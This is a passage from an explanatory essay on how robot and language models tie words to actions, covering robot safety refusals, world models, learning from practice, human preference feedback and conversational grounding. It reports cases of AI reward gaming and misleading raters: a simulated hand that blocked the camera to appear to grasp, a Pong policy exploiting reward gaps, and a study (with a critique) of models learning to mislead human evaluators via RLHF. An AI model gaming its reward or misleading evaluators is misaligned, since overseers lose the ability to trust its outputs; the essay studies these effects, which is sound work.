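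Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a separate vision-language model watched the scene, read the instruction and could hold the arm still before the commit point. The model they mainly used, Qwen3-VL-32B, caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but it raised false alarms on a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It missed every property hazard, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. Its success on the other categories suggests that models of this type contain knowledge about danger. The researchers think training on movements may suppress or bypass this knowledge.

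In the second remedy, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on an equal number of refusals, in which the arm begins a dangerous task and then returns to a safe position. This worked much better. On the real arm, π0 completed 0.4% of dangerous tasks, down from 39.6%, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same. In simulation it still completed 4% of the dangerous tasks. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned the surface features of the instructions it should refuse. If so, a robot that has learned not to hand over a knife might still hand over scissors.

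## Learning from the physical results of actions

Demonstrations show a robot what to do but seldom what happens after a mistake. For example, people recording demonstrations rarely knock over a mug, so a policy trained to imitate them is trained on few examples of a mug lying on its side.

Small errors therefore tend to grow. If the gripper arrives a centimetre too far to the right and nudges the mug, the mug turns, the camera image no longer looks like the demonstrations, and the next movement is likely to be worse. At 50 commands a second, a 20-second task takes 1,000 steps. A policy that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step, and always recovers at once, makes an average of one mistake per task. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 370 of the 1,000 steps off course.

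To do better, a robot has to learn what its movements do. It can learn to predict their results, or it can try the task and see which attempts succeed.

### Predicting what a movement will do

A world model for a robot takes the current state *s* and an action *a* and estimates the next state:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

If a robot's gripper pushes a mug over the edge of a table, the model should predict that the mug will end up on the floor. Training compares the prediction with what the camera recorded next, so nobody has to judge it. If the model predicts that the mug will hang in the air, that counts as an error because the mug fell.

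According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Meta's model V-JEPA 2 was first trained on over a million hours of internet video. It learned to predict an internal summary of the hidden parts of each video instead of their pixels, which let it ignore unpredictable details such as the exact flicker of a reflection. These videos don't record the commands sent to anyone's muscles, so the researchers trained a second version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on 62 hours of robot recordings from the DROID dataset to predict the effect of a robot's movements.

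V-JEPA 2-AC predicts where a sequence of actions would lead. A separate planning program generates possible sequences, and the robot begins the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the robot could grasp and move objects in new environments this way when people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals. The robot had no training on the particular tasks and received no reward.

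V-JEPA 2-AC therefore links movements to their results with very little reliance on human descriptions, but it has no comparable link to words. Someone who wants it to put the mug in the sink has to give it a picture of the mug in the sink, and the word "mug" plays no part in the process.

### Predicting the video and the movement together

A world-action model takes an instruction in words and predicts both a short video of what will happen and the movements that will produce it. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) presented NVIDIA's version, DreamZero, in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video from a picture and a description, then trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed robot in places such as homes, shops and offices.

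The quantity it learns splits into two factors:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{instruction}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}, \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video})$$

The first factor predicts what the cameras will see if the robot follows the instruction. The second, inverse dynamics, infers the movement that would cause a given change in the scene. If the predicted video shows the gripper closing round a mug, inverse dynamics supplies the motor commands for closing it. π0.7 divides the work similarly when a separate world model generates its subgoal images, whereas DreamZero does both jobs in one network. Each of DreamZero's predictions covers 1.6 seconds, and real camera images then replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't build up.

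The instruction appears only in the first factor, so words should affect the arm by changing the video that DreamZero predicts. A single network could still link words directly to movements, but Ye and colleagues found that the movements closely matched the predicted video even when the video was wrong. Most failures came from errors in the video, and an engineer could often tell from watching it whether the robot had misinterpreted the instruction or had interpreted it correctly but carried it out badly.

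Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. Both had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data, and Ye and colleagues trained them further on the same 500 hours. All the tests used unfamiliar places and objects, and the scores gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On ten kinds of task from the training data, DreamZero scored 62.2% and the better of the other two scored 27.4%. On ten kinds of task absent from that data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the scores were 39.5% and 16.3%. The other models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT similarly carried out its familiar task when Fei and colleagues changed the target.

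These scores include partial credit, so they overstate how often the robot finishes a task. In a second set of tests on a single-armed robot trained with DROID, DreamZero scored 49% on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5% of them. The other models completed 12.5% and 7.5%.

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the results. Internet video shows how a shoelace comes undone, while the still images that vision-language models learn from can only show what a shoelace is. Verbs such as "untie" and "iron" describe changes, so a model that predicts changes has more to connect them to. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, since vision-language-action models of the same size scored 0% in a smaller experiment on easy tasks, often hovering near an object without touching it.

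In another experiment, the researchers added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, with no record of motor commands. DreamZero's score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were about 8 and 10 points, so the real gain could be much smaller.

V-JEPA 2-AC and DreamZero use prediction differently. V-JEPA 2-AC can compare several possible movements before choosing one, but the search takes time. DreamZero skips the search and can update its movements about seven times a second. Ye and colleagues discuss this difference in design but didn't test the two models against each other.

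Neither design guarantees that the model represents the mug as a separate thing. The field review in *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) describes OA-WAM, a world-action model that keeps a lasting slot for each object and predicts what will happen to it. Such a slot would be a good candidate for a state about the mug, and researchers could test it by swapping the mug with the bowl and checking whether the slot follows the mug.

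DreamZero still learns its movements by imitation. It predicts what would happen if the robot behaved like the people who operated it, and it doesn't learn from its own failures. Ye and colleagues say that, like most systems that learn by imitation, it is weak at tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as putting a key in a lock.

### Practising with an estimate of progress

Reinforcement learning can learn from failures, but on a real robot each attempt takes minutes and yields only a success or failure at the end. If a robot spends five minutes folding a shirt and fails, that result alone doesn't identify which of its 15,000 commands caused the failure.

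*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence dealt with this. The company's model, also called π∗0.6, is a version of π0.6 that learns from practice using a method called RECAP.

First, the robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The mark determines the reward at each step:

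$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

*C* is a large number, so failing costs far more than being slow.

Next, the researchers train a second network, the value function *V*, to predict from the camera images and the instruction how much reward remains. In a successful attempt, the remaining reward is minus the number of steps left, so the value function estimates progress. Its prediction rises as the shirt gets closer to being folded and drops when the robot makes a mistake.

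RECAP then compares the estimates from before and after a stretch of *N* steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

*A* is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected, and *o* is what the robot observes. Suppose the value function expects a robot reaching for a mug to need another 200 steps, and 50 steps later it expects another 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If the mug slips instead and the estimate goes up to 260 steps, the advantage is −50 − 260 + 200 = −110. (The published version rescales the values, but the reasoning is the same.)

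Finally, the researchers train the policy again on all the data, including the failures. They label each movement "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for that task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. They always label an operator's corrections as positive. When the robot is in use, its prompt includes "Advantage: positive" to get the kind of movement that went better than expected. The quality labels in π0.7's prompt work in much the same way, except that people wrote those labels.

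The labels apply to individual movements rather than whole attempts, so a clumsy grasp in a successful attempt can count as negative, and a good reach in a failed one can count as positive. A person's single mark at the end of an attempt therefore produces many labels for the movements within it.

### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested π∗0.6 on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. They compared it with the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of each task but before it had practised. On espresso and the most varied laundry task, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except that laundry task, which they scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. They also report running the espresso robot for 13 hours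 straight.

The company ran these tests on its own robots, and most of the results mix the robot's own practice with corrections by operators. The researchers used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts, and successes per hour still rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts. On the box task, successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

The clearest test used one orange T-shirt, laid flat in a position from which the robot, after learning by imitation, often folded it with the collar facing down. An attempt counted as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After learning from the results of its own attempts over two rounds of 600, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

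### The last millimetre

RECAP retrains the whole model, which is slow. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) left π0.6 unchanged during practice and trained a much smaller network to adjust the robot's movements at the hardest moment of a task.

The small network needs the information π0.6 has extracted about the scene, but π0.6's internal activity is too large to learn from quickly. Xu and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to compress that activity into one short vector, the RL token, and a decoder to rebuild the original activity from it. Training the pair to rebuild the activity accurately keeps most of the useful information in the vector.

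From then on, π0.6 proposes a short run of movements *ã* and the small network, called the actor, replaces it with its own version *a*. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward *Q* will follow. Training the actor reduces

$$L = -Q(x, a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

where *x* contains the RL token and the position of the arm. The first term favours movements that the critic expects to succeed. The second keeps them close to π0.6's proposal, by an amount that β controls, so the robot doesn't waste hours waving its arm about. The reward is 1 when a person marks a success and 0 otherwise. A reward further in the future counts for slightly less, so the actor also has a reason to hurry.

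Xu and colleagues tried this on four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. The robot practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of data. The success rate for the difficult part of the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. On the charger and the Ethernet cable, where π0.6 was already fairly reliable, the robot learned to do the insertion about three times as fast.

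Practice also changed how the robot inserted the Ethernet cable. Before practice, π0.6 would approach the port, back off, adjust and try again. Afterwards, the robot usually pushed the plug straight in, and if the plug caught, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it, which no demonstration had shown. Half of the practised insertions were faster than any by the expert operators, so the robot could not have learned this speed by copying them.

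Someone or something still has to decide when the small network should take over. During practice, a person made this choice, and Xu and colleagues could then train π0.6 to predict the right moment. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to choose based on the recent history of the task. It can switch between the general model and several specialists, even partway through a movement. When tested on a real task, picking up a connector and inserting it, their system completed 65.7% of trials, compared with 8.6% for the baseline. This work comes from the University of Toronto, so there is now some evidence from outside Physical Intelligence that dividing a task between general and specialist networks helps.

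### Is video missing the sense of touch?

Several companies hope to train robots with humanlike hands mainly on video of people using their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks (2025) argues that this will fail because video doesn't record what hands feel. Brooks has built and sold robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

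Brooks argues that machine learning's successes in speech, images and text each relied on ways of recording signals that engineers or earlier inventors had developed for people. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so nobody knows which parts of it a learning system needs. Brooks calls the plan to teach dexterity without this knowledge "probably dumb".

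He then argues that human hands depend heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long.

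But she does light the match, which suggests that losing touch in the fingertips makes a person slow and clumsy rather than unable to do the task. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, though, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, so the video doesn't show how well a robot could do without either.

The RL Token results count against a strong version of Brooks's argument, in which precise work with contact needs touch sensors. The practising network received three camera images and the position of the joints or gripper, but no touch or force readings, and it still learned to press and wiggle a plug. It probably got some information about force indirectly, because when a plug catches on the edge of a port, the arm stops short of its commanded position, and the position readings show this. π∗0.6 also operated an espresso machine using cameras and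 position readings.

These results don't support the plan that Brooks attacks, however, because the robots learned to press and wiggle by practising on a real plug that resisted, not from video of hands. They also used simple two-fingered grippers, practised one task at a time, and still failed to drive the screw about a third of the time. Brooks would have predicted the success with laundry. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding a towel needs only a pinching grip, precision of one to three centimetres and a camera to check the grip.

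DreamZero is closer to what the humanoid companies propose. A few minutes of human video seemed to help it with tasks such as ironing, but it still could not do fine insertion. Ye and colleagues mention another world-action model with promising results at millimetre precision, so video prediction may not be the obstacle. They also suggest that later models could predict touch or force as well as video. That would answer part of Brooks's complaint, if someone can collect the data. Brooks describes one attempt to do this at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed beside their own. The person's fingers drive the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors, and the person feels some of the forces on the robot's joints.

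On current evidence, a robot can do some precise work without touch if it can practise on the real object. None of these experiments comes close to testing whether a robot without touch could match a person's general skill with small objects.

### Which outcome counts

Practice corrected how the robot aimed the screwdriver, how much force it applied to the Ethernet plug and the timing of nearly everything it did. It did much less to link words to objects. Xu and colleagues left the instruction out of the RL token because each task had only one. Their robot could practise for a week without getting better at telling "plug in the charger" from "plug in the Ethernet cable".

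Practice can improve that link only if the reward depends on the instruction. In an example from *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a robot puts a power adapter on a green plate. This movement earns a reward of 1 if the instruction was to put the adapter on the green plate, but 0 if the instruction was to put it on the yellow plate. Shi and colleagues use this to make new training data from old recordings by changing the instruction and recalculating the reward.

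Their system then keeps a memory of its recent attempts and rewards, and adjusts its behaviour without changing its weights. Across 12 simulated tasks, it raised π0.5's average success rate from 50.9% to 63.4%. On the six tasks absent from its training, the gain was smaller, from 53.3% to 60.6%. Such a robot might discover by trial and error that it should have used the yellow plate, but because the adapter rests equally well on either plate, it could do so only if the reward already reflected which one the person meant.

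The orange T-shirt raises the same issue without ambiguous wording. Cloth folds as easily with the collar down as up, so the robot wasn't wrong about the cloth when it folded the shirt collar down. Someone at Physical Intelligence preferred the collar up, and the robot learned to fold it that way over 1,200 attempts.

Even the robots' speed came from a choice of this kind, since both π∗0.6 and the RL Token system received more reward for finishing sooner. Amin and colleagues counted spilt coffee as a failure in the espresso task. Without that rule, the penalty for each extra step would have favoured spilling coffee whenever that saved time.

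## How human feedback ties concepts to what people mean

The robot that learned to fold an orange T-shirt with its collar up had an advantage, because the person marking its attempts knew exactly what to check. People can recognise many other results even when they can't give a rule for them. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but a formula for judging backflips would have to turn the position and speed of every joint into a score.

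### A backflip from 900 choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's comparisons instead of a formula to teach a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. At first, Hopper moved at random. Every so often, a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one closer to a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

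Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, far more than anyone could watch. So the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would choose. It gives every moment of a clip a number, and the sum of these is the clip's reward *r*. The rewards of two clips then determine a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

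Suppose that in clip A Hopper throws itself backwards and lands on its head, while in clip B it turns only halfway but lands on its foot. Early in training, the reward model might give A a reward of 2 for turning further and B a reward of 1. The formula then gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that the person will prefer A.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chooses A, the prediction was roughly right and the loss is 0.31. Training then raises A's reward and lowers B's in proportion to 0.27, the probability that the model gave to B. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's reward and raises B's in proportion to 0.73, the probability that the model gave to A. With a step size of 0.5, A's reward falls from 2 to 1.63 and B's rises from 1 to 1.37, so the predicted probability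 of choosing A drops to 0.57.

Training changes the reward model's weights rather than the two rewards directly, so the rewards of similar clips change too. After a few choices like this one, the model also gives lower rewards to other landings on the head, including ones nobody has watched. Hopper's policy then trains by reinforcement learning to maximize predicted reward, while people continue to compare new clips. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the simulated robots and game players did.

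The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. The DPO formula for training language models has the same form but needs no separate reward model.

Researchers can also specify a backflip by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, includes a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing. It produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. Comparisons have the advantage that people can choose the better backflip without knowing which features made it better.

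Christiano and colleagues also tested whether these choices conveyed a goal by using eight simulated robot tasks that already had a scoring rule, which they hid from the learning system. With 700 human choices per task, the system performed nearly as well as one trained on the rule itself. People could also set a different goal from the one built into a game. In the racing game Enduro, players score by overtaking, but about 1,300 choices taught the system to stay level with other cars.

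People had to keep making choices throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the reward model learned just part of the goal, and the policy could exploit the gaps. In the table-tennis game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies could go on almost for ever.

### What the rater could see

The reward model learns from a person's judgment of a short clip, and that judgment can be wrong about what happened. In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the rater as if it was holding the object.

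The raters' choices did not distinguish *holding the object* from *appearing to hold it from the camera's angle*. The policy learned the second, presumably because it was easier. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, training had selected for information about the raters' view. The raters meant one thing by "grasp" and rewarded another, and I think we can see this practical problem without deciding what the policy represented.

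The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The raters already understood grasping well enough and only needed to see whether the hand was touching the object.

Short clips can cause similar problems. A rater who watched one second of a robot carrying a mug could not tell whether the mug would end up in the sink. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of the video game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that one- or two-second clips of the game may be too confusing to judge. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but took longer to compare.

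### Convincing answers and correct answers

When raters can't check a language model's answer, it is usually because they lack the time or knowledge. Training may then favour answers that merely sound right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. A person who could consult the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and a person had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

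The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on people's choices between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because people in their pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

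After training, people approved the models' outputs more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly ever more correct. The researchers also looked at outputs that were wrong and counted how often people accepted them:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
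| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model argued for its wrong answers more consistently, and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed all the human evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

These effects are large, but it's doubtful that they reflect ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could not reward an answer for agreeing with it. The code also cut the passages given to the model being trained so short that, in about 86% to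 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correct answers. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed around 50%, which is no better than guessing.

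The missing text was only part of the explanation. When the researchers cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it still didn't fall as reward rose. So the original result seems fragile, and may be partly due to the older model. The replication covers only one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the part in which people judged the outputs. The researchers found that the programming task had also cut off some of the problems, but they didn't rerun it with this fixed.

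*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the same critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that withholding the passage imitates real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. The second argument has some merit, but a rushed rater can still look up one suspicious sentence, which a reward model can't do without the passage. The original paper also presented its training as standard without mentioning either restriction.

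Neither side disputes that training on approval can reward misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback, but they object that the experiment gives little idea of how often it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

The faulty version is useful for studying grounding because it completely removes the link between the reward model and the passage. Without the passage, the reward model is like a rater who can't see depth. It can learn what a good argument sounds like, but nothing ties its preference for an answer to the events in the story. Putting the passage back restored much of that tie, even though the reward model was still trained on human preferences. Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained on the true answers instead. The models' mistakes then misled people far less. When a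 result is easy to measure, developers can also reward it directly without a rater, though this has its own problems.

### Corrections that say what matters

A person can teach a robot faster by correcting it than by comparing clips. If the robot is about to drop a mug, the person can take over the controls, move the arm to where it should have gone and hand control back. The correction refers to a specific mistake in a specific place, so it contains much more information than a choice between two clips.

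A correction also contains movements that the person didn't mean. Suppose someone takes control of a robot to line up a phone charger with its socket. The plug has to move two millimetres to the left, and the operator makes this change every time. They may also raise the robot's elbow a little, by a different amount on each attempt, because it makes no difference to the plug. A robot that imitates every part of the correction will learn the elbow movements too.

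*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two by treating corrections as evidence about a constraint on the robot's movement. The robot uses a version of π0.5 trained on demonstrations of each task and then left unchanged. A small network adjusts the movements π0.5 proposes, as in the RL Token system. Whenever a person takes over, BEE stores both the movement π0.5 proposed and the one the person made instead.

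A third network, the correction model, learns to predict the difference between them. For each part of the movement, it predicts how a person would change the proposal and how much such changes vary. BEE uses these predictions to measure how far a new movement *a* is from what a person would probably have done:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

*D* is the number of values that describe the movement, *â* is the predicted corrected movement, and σ is the predicted spread of the corrections. Training optimizes for movements that are likely to succeed while keeping ρ below a fixed limit.

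Suppose there are only two values, and people's corrections have a spread of 0.5 mm for the plug's sideways position and 2 mm for the elbow's height. A movement that differs from the predicted correction by 1 mm in both would have ρ = ½ × (1²/0.5² + 1²/2²) = ½ × (4 + 0.25), or about 2.1. The sideways error contributes 16 times as much as the elbow error. The robot therefore has to follow the person closely in placing the plug but can try other elbow positions, some of which may work better than the person's.

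Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at the robot maker AgiBot, tested BEE on three tasks with a real two-armed robot and one in simulation. They compared it with RL Token and with DSRL, which leaves the robot model unchanged but learns which starting noise to give it, and which cannot use corrections. All the methods had the same robot time, 90 attempts for each real task and 45 for the simulated one. Each success rate below is a percentage of 60 test attempts.

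| Task | π0.5 before practice | DSRL | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Placing a bowl on a plate (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| Average | 38.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 |

The snack packet is the most impressive case because π0.5 never succeeded at it before practice. The scores for the charger and the cloth cover only the final, most delicate part of each task.

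RL Token may be better than its average suggests. It has no public code, so the researchers wrote their own version, which reached 96.7% on the charger task when it had about three times as much practice data. BEE's advantage is therefore mostly that it learns faster, which matters when a person has to stand by throughout training. On average, people controlled the robot for 30.5% of the training time with BEE and 49.0% with RL Token. On the cloth task, people controlled it for most of the training time even with BEE (65.3%).

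Two further results support the idea that it matters how a robot uses corrections. On the charger task, DAgger, an older method that trains the robot to copy corrections directly, lowered π0.5's success rate from 90.0% to 63.3%. In the seven-joint arm that plugs in the charger, the spread of corrections was about three times as large at the most variable joint as at the most consistent one. Training that pulled every joint equally towards the person's movement would have treated the corrections at both joints as equally deliberate.

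Consistency is only a rough sign of what a person cares about, though. An operator might always tilt the wrist the same way out of habit, and BEE would then treat the tilt as important. They might also care a great deal about a joint but correct it inconsistently because they find it hard to control. Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are scarce, and they leave corrections from several operators for future work. Using several operators would help because they are unlikely to share all the same habits.

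A correction by hand also doesn't come with a reason. If someone pulls the gripper away from a mug, the mug may be the wrong one, too hot, or about to slip. BEE could learn the movement but would have no way to tell these reasons apart. It also has a separate copy of π0.5 for each task, so it doesn't need to learn what any instruction means.

### Corrections in words

A spoken correction can supply the reason, or at least name what should change. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues let people talk to a two-armed robot while it did long tasks such as putting objects into a plastic bag. One policy chose the next instruction in words, and another carried it out. When a person said something like "move a bit to the left", their words replaced the first policy's instruction. The researchers later trained the first policy on these corrections, so that it learned to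 produce the same instructions in similar situations. The coaching of π0.7 on the air fryer worked in much the same way.

This works only if the robot can already move left when someone says "left", because the correction teaches it when a person would use the word, not the word itself. This fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that communicative grounding adjusts representations that are already about something. If "left" had sent the arm to a memorised place on the table, as "mug" did for SmolVLA, telling the robot to move left would only have produced another mistake.

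Spoken corrections also require less equipment and skill than taking control of a robot's arm, which should make them more practical in a home. But they are less precise. An operator could move a plug into a socket faster than anyone could guide it there with spoken instructions, so the two kinds of correction probably suit different mistakes.

### Asking before answering

In all these cases, it is mostly the person who finds out that the machine has misunderstood. When people talk to each other, both of them check for misunderstandings, often before anything has gone wrong.

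Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied whether language models do the same. They looked for three kinds of remark, which they call grounding acts. A *clarification* checks the meaning of what the other person said. A *follow-up* asks for more information about it. An *acknowledgment*, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

In one example, a student learning English says that she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". Her teacher asks whether she means a head girl. Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 congratulates her and says that leading a class is a big responsibility. The reply is friendly and quite possibly true, but it doesn't clarify what position the student holds.

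The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write that person's next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the original and the generated messages, and its labels were fairly accurate when checked against the researchers' own.

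On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, 27.9% of people's messages were follow-ups, compared with 10.8% of the model's. Acknowledgments made up 12.9% of people's messages and 1.1% of the model's. People asked for clarification in only 3.1% of their messages, and the model never did.

Asking more often isn't always better, so the researchers also measured whether the model used grounding acts at the same points as people. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People differed a lot about when to ask follow-up questions in emotional support, scoring 0.36 against the original supporter, but the model scored much lower, at 0.12.

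To look for the cause, they then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages. Training it on examples of instructions being followed made no clear difference to its agreement with people. In the second stage, preference training with DPO, agreement fell for all three kinds of act as training went on.

After preference training, the model's follow-ups fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but its acknowledgments, such as "I see", rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and some came at times when people wouldn't have given one. The preferences in this experiment were synthetic. But in a separate set of models trained on preferences from real people, grounding acts became rarer on average and agreement with people fell by around 40%, so synthetic data can't be the only cause.

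The preference data may explain why this happens. In the data used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues think the cause is that raters judge one reply at a time. A rater who compares a full answer with "Which mug do you mean?" will often prefer the full answer, because the question only helps later in the conversation, when the model avoids a mistake, and the rater never sees that part. Raters who judged the robot hand that hid the object from the camera also lacked information they needed, in their case because the picture left it out.

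Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve the problem. A prompt instructing it to use clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgments raised its rate of follow-ups from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above people's, but its agreement with people about when to follow up rose only to 0.26. It rarely asked for clarification, and the timing matched people's slightly less well than chance.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the gap could be much larger or smaller in current models. It can also be reversed. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied a task in which one person tells another how to build something out of blocks. When an instruction was ambiguous, the human builders usually went ahead without asking about it. Language models given the same instructions sometimes asked for clarification, for example about the plane in which to mirror a structure.

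I would not take this as evidence that the models were better or worse than people at establishing a shared meaning. Guessing is often a sensible way to find out what someone means when mistakes are easy to see and easy to fix. If a builder puts a block in the wrong place, the other person can point it out and the builder can move it in a few seconds. But a supporter who misunderstands a distressed person may never find out, because that person can end the conversation.

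A household robot will face both situations. If it isn't sure which of two empty mugs to put in the sink, it may as well pick one and let its owner object. But it should ask before filling one of them with boiling water if it isn't sure which to fill and one belongs to a toddler. To learn when to ask and when to guess, it would need feedback on what happened afterward. A rater who compares two replies, or two seconds of video, can't provide that.

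## Rewards measured in the world and where they miss human aims

A rater who compares two replies can't see which one would have helped. An alternative is to let the system act and base the reward on the result. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should do most of their learning this way. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver has since taken the idea to a new London laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, which its investors Huang and Lin describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

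### Judging a recipe or tasting the cake

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which a person judges an action without seeing its consequences. Suppose an expert rejects a system's recipe for chocolate cake with beetroot after only reading it. Even if the cake would have been delicious, the system gets no signal that the recipe was good. Its recipes can improve only as far as the expert can recognise a good one on paper, which Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance.

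A grounded reward depends on what happens after the system acts. For example, if a system writes a cake recipe, someone can bake the cake, eat it and report whether it tasted good. Silver and Sutton count this report as grounded, even though it comes from a person, because it measures a consequence of the recipe. By this standard, the robot that folded the orange T-shirt had a grounded reward, since someone judged the finished shirt. Chatbots seldom get grounded rewards from preference training.

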